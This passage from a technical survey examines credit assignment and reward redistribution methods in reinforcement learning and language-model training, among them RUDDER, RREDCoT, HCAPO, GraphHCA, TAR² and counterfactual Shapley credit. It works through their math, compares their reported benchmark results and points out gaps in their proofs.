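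A Shapley value depends on words that come later in the response. Integrated gradients do too, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoided them in RUDDER because of the extra variance. RED and SCAR also differ from RUDDER's theory, in which a step's reward is the change in the expected final score, given what the agent is likely to do next. They score a fragment as it stands, using a reward model that has learned only from finished responses. Cao and colleagues note that $v(S)$ would ideally be the average score after the language model had filled in the missing parts, but they use blanks because that is more practical.

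### Segments of a reasoning trace

When a program can check the answer, the expected final score is the chance that the model's answer will be right. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. A direct way to estimate the chance after each segment of the chain is to have the model finish it several times from that point and count how often the answer is right. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used 100 GPU-hours to do this for only 30 questions, with up to 40 segments per chain.

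RREDCoT, which comes from the research group that developed RUDDER, replaces the sampling with a cheaper estimate. After each segment, the model can either stop and answer or go on thinking, so the value at that point has two parts. For the first part, the method uses the probability that the model would give to the correct answer $y^*$ if it had to answer immediately. For the second, it uses the probability that the model gives to a reference solution $u^*$, which many training datasets include. The share of credit for segment $u_t$ is proportional to the change in both:

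$$\sigma_t\propto\big[p(y^*\mid x,u_{\le t})-p(y^*\mid x,u_{<t})\big]+\big[p(u^*\mid x,u_{\le t})-p(u^*\mid x,u_{<t})\big].$$

A language model can act as its own predictor for RUDDER's difference in action values, with each segment of text credited by how much it changes the model's probability of the correct answer. A segment that raises this probability from 10% to 60% receives a large share of the reward, and a later mistake that lowers it to 30% receives a negative share. The model only has to score existing text, which is much faster than generating new text.

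To keep the number of segments manageable, the method first cuts the chain at markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain about its next token. The remaining cuts therefore tend to fall where the reasoning could have gone another way.

The shares multiply the usual GRPO update. Ielanskyi and colleagues use RUDDER's theorem to assert that the best policy stays the same if the shares add up to 1. In their main experiment, they divide each share by the sum of all the shares' absolute values, so the results add up to 1 only if no share is negative.

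They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps, with the following accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT leads on four of the five, but by modest margins. AIME has 30 questions and the model answered each one eight times, so the lead on AIME 2024 is 14 answers out of 240. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation and had access to the reference solutions. If a problem has several very different solutions, progress towards one that isn't in the dataset can look like no progress, and Ielanskyi and colleagues concede that the estimates could then be nonsensical.

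### Hindsight credit for agents

Two benchmarks are especially common in research on language models that act as agents in an environment that responds to them. In ALFWorld, the agent carries out household tasks by typing commands, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description. In both, each step is a whole action, and most of the reward comes at the end.

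Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how likely an action was once the outcome is known, but an agent that writes its actions in ordinary language has far too many possible actions for a simple classifier. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself to make this estimate. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability that the model now assigns to the action it took. It averages the log-probabilities of the action's tokens so that long actions don't automatically score lower.

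To get the hindsight ratio, one would divide this score $h_t$ by the action's score without the outcome. HCAPO divides by the average over the $T$ actions in the episode instead:

$$\rho_t=\frac{h_t}{\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}h_k}.$$

The method limits $\rho_t$ to a fixed range and multiplies it by the episode's discounted reward. It then standardizes the result and adds this correction to GRPO's advantage, but ignores negative corrections in successful episodes.

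HCAPO's change of denominator can give a routine action more credit than a decisive one. Suppose an episode has a routine action that scores 0.9 whether or not the prompt includes the outcome, and a decisive action whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the outcome is included. Dividing each action's score with the outcome by its score without it gives the correct ratios, 1 and 3. HCAPO instead divides 0.9 and 0.6 by their average, 0.75, and gets 1.2 and 0.8.

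*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) fixes this by scoring every action with and without the outcome. It divides the first score by the second, then divides each ratio by the episode's average ratio. In the example, this gives a weight of 0.5 for the routine action and 1.5 for the decisive one. RELACE multiplies the episode's discounted reward by each action's weight and compares the result with those of other actions the agent took from the same state. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 73.8% of the time without hindsight weights, 75.8% with the hindsight score alone and 79.4% with the full method.

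If an episode's reward is zero, every step's weighted share is also zero, so the weights can't show which step went wrong. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also describe the weights as measuring "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". For example, an action that names a product may become more likely just because the outcome in the prompt mentions the same product.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to do without hindsight probabilities. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the probability of eventual success from state $s$, and let action $a$ lead to state $s'$. Then

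$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}.$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule. The second assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state, and that the chance of success depends only on the state. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio, $\log\Phi(s')-\log\Phi(s)$, as the credit. In such tasks, hindsight credit therefore has the same form as RUDDER's step reward, but measures the change in the log of the success probability.

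To estimate $\Phi$, Zhu and colleagues pool eight attempts at the same task and merge identical states into a graph. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the method works backwards from there:

$$\hat\Phi(s)=0.95\sum_a\hat q(a\mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s'_a),$$

where $\hat q(a\mid s)$ is how often the agent chose $a$ in that state and $s'_a$ is the state it led to. The factor of 0.95 makes detours cost something.

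Suppose four attempts reach a kitchen. Two open the fridge and both succeed. The other two open a cabinet and one succeeds. Ignoring the factor of 0.95, the value is 0.75 in the kitchen, 1 after opening the fridge and 0.5 after opening the cabinet. Opening the fridge gets a credit of $\log(1/0.75)=0.29$, while opening the cabinet gets −0.41, even in the attempt that succeeded. GraphHCA then standardizes the credit among the actions from each state and adds it to GRPO's advantage. States that occur only once get no step credit. The extra calculations take less than 0.1% of the training time, compared with about 8% for HCAPO's scoring.

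All three papers report large gains over GRPO. They also include GiGPO, an earlier method that uses no hindsight and compares the returns that followed different actions from the same state. The success rates with a 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Paper's method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | New method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
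| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| RELACE | 83.3% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |

GiGPO already achieves most of the improvement in almost every case. This is good evidence that judging actions separately helps on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence for hindsight in particular. A variant of HCAPO that shares credit between neighbouring steps did better on ALFWorld, scoring 96.9%.

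With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO on ALFWorld were 14.2 points for HCAPO, 24.6 for GraphHCA and 18.5 for RELACE. These gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers report different results for GRPO itself. At the same model size, GRPO's success rate on WebShop ranges from 56.8% in the HCAPO paper to 71.4% in the RELACE paper, and the latter is higher than HCAPO's own 68.5%.

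### Turns in a conversation

GraphHCA and RELACE can compare actions only when several attempts pass through the same state, which rarely happens in free conversation. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates comparisons by writing each training scenario in two versions that differ in one private fact. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. No plan is right in both versions, because in the first she can attend and wants him to review a slide, while in the second she can't attend, so he should present in her place.

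In their method, PaCPO, the agent plays the same role in both versions. After every turn, it writes down the plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and a program checks that plan against both versions. The potential after turn $t$ is

$$\Phi_t=0.25\,m_t+0.10\,d_t.$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the plan fits its own version and 0 otherwise. To get $d_t$, the method subtracts 1 from $m_t$ if the plan from the other version would fit too. It counts $d_t$ only once the agent has had access to the private fact in both conversations. PaCPO uses $d_t$ for potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the start and the end, so the total reward stays the same.

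Suppose Leo at first plans to present in both versions. In the version where Maya can attend, his potential is 0. He then asks whether she can attend, and after her answer he plans to review the slide instead. The potential rises to 0.35, so this turn gets a reward of 0.35, and the last turn gets the final reward minus 0.35.

Kang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and counted a conversation as successful if the plan worked and the conversation supported it. Before training, the model succeeded in 20.4% of the 240 test tasks. PPO raised this to 25.0%, GRPO to 26.3% and PaCPO to 28.3%, so PaCPO led GRPO by only five tasks. GRPO and PaCPO both produced working plans in 52.9% of tasks. PaCPO did better because its conversations supported the plan more often, although its turn-by-turn checks don't measure that support.

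## Does the original objective survive when the redistribution is learned?

The proof that redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged assumes that each episode keeps the same total reward and that the agent maximizes the expected total. A learned redistribution may not preserve the totals. Many learning algorithms also don't maximize the plain total, because they discount later rewards or judge an action only by the rewards that follow it.

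### When the totals are slightly wrong

Let $G(\tau)$ be the original return of an episode and $\hat G(\tau)$ the total of its learned step rewards. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every episode. Their averages under any policy then also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for those averages, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the original reward and $\hat\pi$ for the best under the learned one. Then

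$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon .$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward, and the other two follow from the bound on the error. An agent that finds $\hat\pi$ therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, if two policies earn 10 and 9.2 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the model might score them 9.5 and 9.7. The agent then picks the second policy and loses 0.8. A constant error doesn't change which policy is best, since it shifts every policy's score equally. More generally, if $\hat G-G$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, the loss is at most $b-a$.

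Regression doesn't provide such a limit, because it minimizes the average error over past episodes. Suppose 1 in 10,000 stored episodes contains an unusual manoeuvre, and the model overrates those episodes by 100 points but predicts all the others perfectly. The average error is 0.01 points. But if a policy always uses the manoeuvre, the model overrates that policy by 100 points, so the agent may give up almost 100 points of real return to adopt it.

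If the average error on the data is $\eta$, the average error under a new policy is at most $C\eta$, where $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy makes any episode more likely than it was in the data. In the example, $C$ is 10,000, and $C\eta$ is the full 100 points. This factor can grow exponentially with episode length. If a policy raises the probability of an action from 0.5 to 1 at each of 20 steps, it makes that sequence of actions about a million times as likely. For episodes that never occurred in the data, the factor has no limit. Collecting new episodes and refitting the model can correct such errors, but only after the policy has started to exploit them.

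*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that its method, AREL, leaves the best policies unchanged if the regression error is zero. But AREL minimizes the regression error plus a penalty on the variance of the step rewards, which generally leaves some error in their totals. In a task where agents push a ball together, performance fell when the penalty was zero or very large, so the best setting probably met the theorem's condition only approximately.

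For its StarCraft experiments, AREL also kept some of the original reward at the end of the episode:

$$\alpha\,\hat r_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf 1[t=T]\,G(\tau),\qquad \alpha=0.8 .$$

This reduces the error in the total from $\varepsilon$ to $0.8\varepsilon$, and the bound on the loss from $2\varepsilon$ to $1.6\varepsilon$. In one StarCraft scenario, the win rate was about 10% lower when the agents learned from the redistributed reward alone. This would be expected if the original reward corrects mistakes in the learned one, although the original reward could also help in other ways.

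A low training loss doesn't show whether errors in the totals matter. A better test is to run the trained policy on fresh episodes and compare the average learned total with the average return, then do the same for another policy, such as one trained on the original reward. If the learned totals rank the two policies in the wrong order, the agent is optimizing a different objective.

### Discounting a reward after moving it

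A redistribution that moves a reward of $G$ from step $T$ to an earlier step $t$ must shrink it to $\gamma^{T-t}G$ to preserve its discounted value. Without this correction, earlier credit makes a policy look better. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$ and 100-step episodes, the learner values a policy that returns 1, with all the credit at step 80, at 0.45, while it values a policy that returns 0.8, with all the credit at step 10, at 0.72. It therefore prefers the worse policy.

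Discounting also weakens RUDDER's compensation at the end of the episode. Suppose the predictor gives a worthless first action a reward of 0.8, and the compensation subtracts 0.8 a hundred steps later. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty counts for only 0.29, so the action still appears to be worth 0.51. More training won't remove this error if the predictor keeps making the same mistake.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because its formula includes the discount factor. Applied to RUDDER's predictions, it would change the step reward from $g_t-g_{t-1}$ to $\gamma g_t-g_{t-1}$. The worthless action would then earn 0.792, each later step would subtract 0.008 while the prediction stayed too high, and the last correction would subtract 0.8. The discounted sum of these rewards is zero.

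RUDDER uses $\gamma=1$, so this objection applies mainly to people who combine redistribution with a discounting algorithm. Whether the result is worse also depends on what the designer wants. Discounting is often used only to make learning easier, and it can distort the objective even without redistribution. With $\gamma=0.99$, a terminal reward of 0.7 after 50 steps is worth 0.42 at the start, more than the 0.37 for a reward of 1 after 100 steps. If the designer cares about the undiscounted score, moving the reward earlier may reduce or increase this distortion. Training with and without the $\gamma^{T-t}$ correction and comparing the policies' undiscounted scores would show which happens in a given task.

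### Step rewards that depend on the future

Exact totals and no discounting are still not enough for many algorithms. Suppose an episode has two steps and only the second action matters. The good action gives a return of 1 and the bad one gives 0.5. After the episode, a redistribution puts the whole return on step 1 if the second action was good, and on step 2 if it was bad:

| Second action | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total | Reward-to-go at step 2 |
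|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every episode keeps its total reward, so the policy that always picks the good action is still the best. But an algorithm that uses reward-to-go credits the good action with 0 and the bad one with 0.5, so it learns the bad action, and more episodes would only reinforce this.

Let $p$ be the probability of the good action. The expected total is

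$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{step 1}}+\underbrace{0.5\,(1-p)}_{\text{step 2}}=0.5+0.5\,p ,$$

which rises by 0.5 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. When an algorithm updates the second action, it normally ignores the reward for step 1, because an action can't affect rewards that came before it. Here the redistribution breaks that rule. The ignored part rises by 1 and the remaining part falls by 0.5, so the agent moves in the wrong direction.

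Using information from the future doesn't always reverse the agent's preference between actions. If a share $s$ of the return $G$ goes to the current and later steps, the agent learns from $sG$. With returns of 1 for the good action and 0.5 for the bad one, it prefers the bad action only if the good action's share is less than half the bad action's. For example, with integrated gradients, the agent in the key-and-door task still learns to open the door, but from a smaller reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object to the variance of such methods, but the two-step example shows that these methods can also make the agent prefer the wrong action.

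Even an equal split of the return across steps can give the worse action a higher reward-to-go if the agent's choice affects the length of the episode. Suppose that after ten steps, one action ends the episode immediately with a return of 1, while another continues to step 100 and returns 0.5. An equal split gives the first action a reward-to-go of 1/11, or about 0.09. The second gets 0.45, because 90 of its 100 shares are still to come.

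Several published methods are vulnerable to this problem when they train with reward-to-go. In attention-based credit and SCAR, the reward for a word can depend on later words, although both can leave part of the score at the end, which offers some protection. In the two-step example, the agent learns the good action only if more than half of the return stays at the end, but SCAR's summarization experiments left none there. Tang and colleagues' transformer for segment totals also reads later steps, and Corcoll and colleagues' language model chooses the causes of an outcome after the outcome is in its input.

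RUDDER's prediction differences avoid the problem because each depends only on the episode so far. RED does too, since it scores the response after each token, as do regression methods in which a step's reward depends only on the current state and action. AREL hides later steps from its temporal attention. (As printed, its formula sets the scores of later steps to zero before turning them into weights, which would still leave those steps some weight, so it would be worth checking the code.)

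An algorithm that evaluates every action by the full return, as basic GRPO does, also gets the right answer in the two-step example. But redistribution doesn't change the full return, so the algorithm makes the same updates it would have made without redistribution and gets no benefit from the new step rewards.

To test a method for this problem, researchers could fix the first part of an episode, let the agent continue in different ways and see whether the rewards for the fixed part change. If they do, researchers can then average those past rewards separately for each action the agent might take next. The difference between two of these averages equals the error in comparing the actions by reward-to-go. In the two-step example, the past reward is 1 after the good action and 0 after the bad one, so the good action's true advantage of 0.5 appears as a disadvantage of 0.5.

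### The reward that RUDDER's Atari agent used

RUDDER's theory relies on compensation at the end of an episode. In its Atari version, the agent receives the change in the LSTM's prediction as a reward while it plays, so PPO can learn from the new rewards before the game is over. The formula for these rewards contains no compensation, so an error in the final prediction changes their total.

As a safeguard, Arjona-Medina and colleagues calculate a quality score from the final prediction $\hat g_T$ and the actual return $g$. They rescale the rewards so that the largest return so far has a size of 10. With their settings, the score is

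$$q=1-\frac{|g-\hat g_T|}{2},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. PPO then uses a weighted average of the advantages calculated from the original and the redistributed rewards:

$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{original}}+q\,A_{\text{redistributed}} .$$

The agent learns only from the redistributed reward if the prediction is perfect, and only from the original reward if the prediction is wrong by 2 points or more.

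Applying a single value of $q$ to the whole update is like training on a total of $G+q(\hat G-G)$, so the maximum loss falls from $2\varepsilon$ to $2q\varepsilon$. If $q$ also reflected the largest error $\varepsilon$, the bound would be $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon/2)$, which is never more than 1 point on the ten-point scale. But $q$ may not reflect that error, because it comes from episodes the agent has already played, and the predictor may do much worse on episodes from a better policy. Using a separate $q$ for each episode would make the weight of an early action depend on how the game ended, which brings back the problem of future-dependent credit.

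The results in some games suggest that these concerns are realistic. In Hero, the final score fell from 32,383 with ordinary PPO to 15,068 with RUDDER, and the team observed spurious redistributed rewards. In Q*bert, it fell from 28,763 to 16,631, and the LSTM had overfitted to the first levels. A predictor trained mainly on early levels may well be wrong about episodes that go further. In both games, however, the agent may have had the right objective but learned it slowly. Plotting the redistributed total against the game score during training would help distinguish these explanations. If the total rose while the score fell, the agent would be optimizing something other than the score. Repeating the runs with compensation would show how much of the drop in score came from incorrect totals.

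### Dividing the return among several agents

In a team, a method may have to divide the return among agents as well as steps. AREL gives the whole team one reward per step, so no agent can gain at the expense of another. TAR² (temporal-agent reward redistribution) gives each agent its own reward. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for agent $i$ at step $t$ as

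$$r_{i,t}=w_t\,w_{i,t}\,G(\tau),\qquad \sum_t w_t=1,\qquad \sum_i w_{i,t}=1 .$$

The weights $w_t$ divide the return among the steps, and the weights $w_{i,t}$ divide each step's part among the agents.

The revised version, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), criticizes some earlier guarantees for depending on the accuracy of a regression model. The criticism is fair for AREL, and the $2\varepsilon$ bound shows how much harm the inaccuracy can do. In TAR², a network produces only rough scores for each contribution, and a fixed calculation converts them into shares that add up to 1. The team's total is therefore exact even if the network is badly wrong. RUDDER's compensation gives the same guarantee for a single agent.

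Both versions go further and present TAR² as potential-based shaping. The original proof assumes $\gamma=1$ and uses as agent $i$'s potential the part of the return it has received so far:

$$\Phi_{i,t}=G(\tau)\sum_{k\le t}w_k\,w_{i,k}.$$

Each new reward is the change in this quantity, but that alone doesn't preserve the original objective. Any series of bonuses can be written as changes in its own running total, including the bonuses that made the simulated bicycle go round in circles. The usual proof also requires a potential that doesn't depend on the future and returns to zero at the end of the episode. This potential fails both conditions, because it includes the final return from the first step onward and, by the end, equals everything the agent has received.

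If a learned redistribution gives agent $i$ a share $\sigma_i(\tau)$ of the team's return $G(\tau)$ over the whole episode, the agent's rewards add up to $\sigma_i(\tau)G(\tau)$. With only one agent, the share is always 1, so each episode keeps its total reward and the optimal policy doesn't change. With several agents, one of them may be able to gain by increasing its share even if the team's return falls.

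Suppose a footballer can pass or shoot. Passing gives the team an expected return of 10, of which the player gets 30%, while shooting gives the team 6, of which the player gets 80%. The player gets 3 for passing and 4.8 for shooting, so it learns to shoot, even though all the players' shares add up to 100% in both cases.

This example also contradicts the claim by Kapoor and colleagues that redistribution keeps the direction of each agent's policy gradient. They show that an agent's reward is the team's return multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and conclude that only the size of the update can change. But that number is the agent's share, which varies between episodes. Multiplying returns of 10 and 6 by 0.3 and 0.8 gives 3 and 4.8, which reverses their order.

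The formal definition of the new reward in both versions adds the redistributed reward to the original one, which limits the damage. The player now earns 13 for passing and 10.8 for shooting, so it passes. If returns are never negative, the agent's total always lies between $G$ and $2G$. Let $\hat\pi$ be its best policy for the combined reward and $\pi^*$ its best policy for the team, with its teammates' policies fixed. Then

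$$2J(\hat\pi)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[(1+\sigma_i)G]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[(1+\sigma_i)G]\ge J(\pi^*),$$

so the team still gets at least half of the return it could have had. However, the revised version's pseudocode calculates each agent's return from the redistributed rewards alone, in which case this guarantee doesn't apply. Its experiments also use $\gamma=0.99$ in episodes of up to 100 steps, although the proof assumes no discounting. And because the weights depend on how the episode ended, TAR² is exposed to the problem of future-dependent credit as well.

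Kapoor and colleagues tested the first version of TAR² in a simplified StarCraft battle between five marines and six enemies. It did better than an equal split of the reward, a single reward at the end, and AREL, but worse than the game's own step-by-step rewards. The revised paper reports faster learning and better final performance than strong alternatives in StarCraft battles and simulated football. Any incentive for agents to enlarge their own share evidently did not prevent learning in these tasks. However, the revised paper also warns that rewarding agents only for their own contributions can make them greedy.

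To test this directly, researchers could fix the policies of all but one agent, then train the remaining agent once on its TAR² reward and once on the team's return. If training on the TAR² reward gave the agent a larger share but the team a lower return, the objective would have changed. Equal team returns across a range of tasks, including some where helping a teammate reduces an agent's own share, would suggest that the problem has little practical effect.

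## Does the credit land on the steps that caused the outcome?

A redistribution can keep the total exact and still reward the wrong steps. In the key-and-door task, step rewards of 0, 1 and 0 add up to the right return for a success, but all the credit goes to the waiting step. The total is easy to check because the agent observes the return, but checking where the credit goes requires an independent way to find out which steps caused the outcome, and researchers don't agree on what that should be.

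### Misplaced credit in RUDDER's Atari games

Some of RUDDER's failures on Atari games came from misplaced credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found spurious rewards in Hero, explaining away in Double Dunk (a basketball game), and overfitting to early levels in Q*bert, where scores fell by roughly half. Spurious rewards and explaining away can both occur even when every total is exact.

RUDDER's LSTM was supposed to limit spurious rewards, because the errors in its successive predictions mostly cancel. To see how much this can help, suppose each prediction has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors at neighbouring steps have correlation $\rho$. The step reward is the difference between two predictions, so the variance of its error is

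$$\mathrm{Var}(e_t-e_{t-1})=2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 point and the errors are independent, as they might be in a network without memory, each step gets a false reward of about 1.4 points. With a correlation of 0.99, the false reward is about 0.14 points. The false rewards sum to the last error minus the first, so the total can look right even when nearly every step's reward is wrong.

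Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that an LSTM predicts more accurately because it can reuse a stored key event instead of inferring it again. The results in Hero suggest that these advantages reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

### A test of skill and luck

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small decision process in which the causes are known. The agent's first action sends it down one of two branches, and the actions in the middle have no effect. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, whatever the agent does. The agent chooses every action at random.

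They argue that a good method should give both the first and the last action more credit after a success on the skill branch than on the luck branch, and should give the last action on the luck branch no credit. They report that no prominent earlier method meets all these conditions.

It helps to work out what the earlier formulas give when their probabilities are exact. For an episode that earns 1, with no discounting, the credits are:

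| Method | First action, skill | First action, luck | Last action, skill | Last action, luck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole return | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RUDDER, before compensation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hindsight credit, return form | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| COCOA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every method in the table gives the first action the same credit on both branches, which supports the main complaint. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to a different cause in each type of method. Discounting assigns credit by recency. Learned predictors such as RUDDER's do not separate the agent's influence from chance. Hindsight methods evaluate each action separately, which ignores the combined effect of the actions that follow.

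The credit for the last action on the luck branch is less clear-cut. Li and colleagues report that only the advantage and their own method give this action zero credit, but with exact probabilities most of these formulas do. Errors in learned estimates or different definitions could explain the discrepancy. Li and colleagues summarize hindsight credit as the ratio itself, which is 1 for an irrelevant action, while the advantage formula of Harutyunyan and colleagues subtracts 1. RUDDER's zero also leaves 0.5 to add as compensation after a lucky win, and an implementation that adds it at the last step would credit the last action.

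Equal credit for the first action isn't necessarily a mistake either. An agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so neither choice is better for it yet. The skill branch becomes better only as the agent learns the right last action. The advantage measures what helps on average, so it can differ from the test, which measures what helped in one particular episode.

### Replacing actions and replaying the episode

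The remedy that Li and colleagues propose treats the actions in an episode as the members of a team and divides the outcome with Shapley values, which SCAR uses to divide a score among phrases. To measure the effect of a set of actions $Z$, a simulator replays the episode with those actions replaced by new draws from a baseline policy. If $Y$ is the actual return and $Y_Z$ the return of the replay, the credit for action $t$ is

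$$\phi_t=\mathbb{E}_Z\big[f(Z\cup\{t\})-f(Z)\big],\qquad f(Z)=Y-\mathbb{E}[Y_Z],$$

where $Z$ is the set of actions that come before action $t$ in a random order. During training, the baseline is the agent's current policy.

Take a success on the skill branch. If the simulator replaces only the first action, the agent stays on the branch half the time and earns 1, and otherwise moves to the luck branch and earns 0.5 on average. The replay averages 0.75, so $f=0.25$. Replacing only the last action gives an average of 0.5, and so does replacing both, so $f=0.5$ in each case. The middle actions have no effect, which leaves two orders to average:

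$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{first}}&=\tfrac12(0.25)+\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)=0.125,\\
\phi_{\text{last}}&=\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.5-0.25)=0.375.
\end{aligned}
$$

The two credits add up to 0.5, the amount by which this episode beat the average. On the luck branch, both actions' credits average to zero over wins and losses, so the method passes the test. But the first action's credit on the skill branch would also average to zero over successes and failures, because that action gets −0.125 when the last action is wrong.

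The method assumes that chance is independent for every combination of state and action. If the state and action in the replay match the recorded ones, the simulator reuses the recorded result, and otherwise it draws a new one. Li and colleagues point out that any decision process can be described this way without changing its best policy, although they list correlated noise among the cases their approach excludes.

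The assumption can change the credit in a single episode. If the agent wins on the luck branch and its last action is then replaced, the simulator tosses the coin again, so the replay may lose. The published procedure therefore gives the first and last actions about 0.19 each after a win and about −0.19 each after a loss, so their credit is zero only on average. If the coin landed the same way whatever the agent did, the last action would always get exactly zero. Both assumptions about chance give the same frequencies of wins and losses, so no amount of ordinary play could show which is right.

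Li and colleagues also prove that the values leave the expected policy gradient unchanged, but the proof seems to have a gap. It treats the sum of all the values as a single reward for the whole episode, while the update multiplies each value by the gradient for its own step. In the example, a correct last action gets 0.375 and a wrong one gets −0.375, a difference of 0.75 instead of the true 1. The other 0.25 goes to the first action, whose credit depends on what the agent does later. The agent still learns the correct last action here, but from a weaker signal.

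### How the method performs

For training, Li and colleagues extended the process to 100 steps and gave the luck branch its reward near the start. They compared PPO using their values with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight other credit-assignment methods, over 50 runs per condition. Without added noise, several of the other methods did as well as theirs or better. When every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 3, their method outperformed all the others, and REINFORCE and ordinary PPO failed.

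In a task with larger noise where only the first of 100 actions mattered, the method succeeded in every run, while REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%. The method needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO but twice as many simulated steps per episode, so it used about half as much simulation overall.

Another test used chains of 5 to 25 correct actions with a tempting way out at every step, and each agent's memory started with one perfect episode. Only the proposed method still worked beyond ten steps, but it needed a replay scheme that revisits high-credit episodes and failed with the values alone. It also used 16 replays per episode on this task and did not beat the other methods when all the simulation was counted.

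Li and colleagues got these good results on tasks they built to have sparse causes, noise or long delays, and they leave tests on Atari and MuJoCo to future work. Their method also requires resetting the simulator to earlier states. None of the competing methods did this, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from Shapley values and how much from being able to replay an episode.

Even a fully understood task may not have a single correct assignment of credit. In one example, an agent on a small grid picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline is an agent that acts at random, nearly every step deserves similar credit, because a mistake at any of them would probably have ruined the attempt. If the baseline is an agent that already heads for the goal but ignores walls, the moves after the door deserve almost none. With either baseline, picking up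 the key and opening the door deserve about equal credit. Knowing what causes success in a toy task therefore shows which steps can matter, but how much each one matters depends on what the agent would otherwise have done.

### Checking credit by running the actions again

Nobody knows in advance the true credit for each step a language agent takes, but researchers can estimate it by going back to a step, trying other actions and counting how often the agent then succeeds. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used this method in ALFWorld, a household-task benchmark, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that did not learn during the test.

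At each chosen turn, Zhang compared the original action $a$ with four alternatives $a_1,\dots,a_4$. If $p(a)$ is the chance of success after taking $a$ and letting the agent carry on, the credit is

$$p(a)-\tfrac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}p(a_k).$$

The study covered four turns in each of 43 episodes and ran every action 16 times. It then repeated the measurement independently, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The two sets of results should agree if replay measures credit reliably.

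The two measurements agreed well on the size of the effects but much less on their order, with a Pearson correlation of 0.736 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of only 0.330. A likely reason is that a few turns had large effects that both measurements found, while most had effects close to zero, whose order was mainly chance. Only 3 of the 172 turns had an effect clearly different from zero.

Sixteen runs per action are too few to detect small effects. If every action has a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the credit is $\sqrt{0.3125/16}$, or about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 125 runs per action, or 625 per turn for the action taken and its four alternatives.

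The two measurements agreed better within episodes. They put 103 of 150 untied pairs of turns in the same order. The median rank correlation was 0.6 across the 29 of 43 episodes for which Zhang could calculate it. The other episodes had too many ties.

Zhang checked two published ways of scoring steps against an earlier set of replays. An adaptation of HCAPO's hindsight score had a median rank correlation of 0.019 with the replay results, which is indistinguishable from zero. A 72-billion-parameter model acting as a judge reached 0.114, a small but statistically significant association, though it was not clearly better than one shuffled set of the judge's own scores. With only three runs per action, the replays were noisy enough to obscure part of any real association, so these figures don't show that the hindsight score is worthless.

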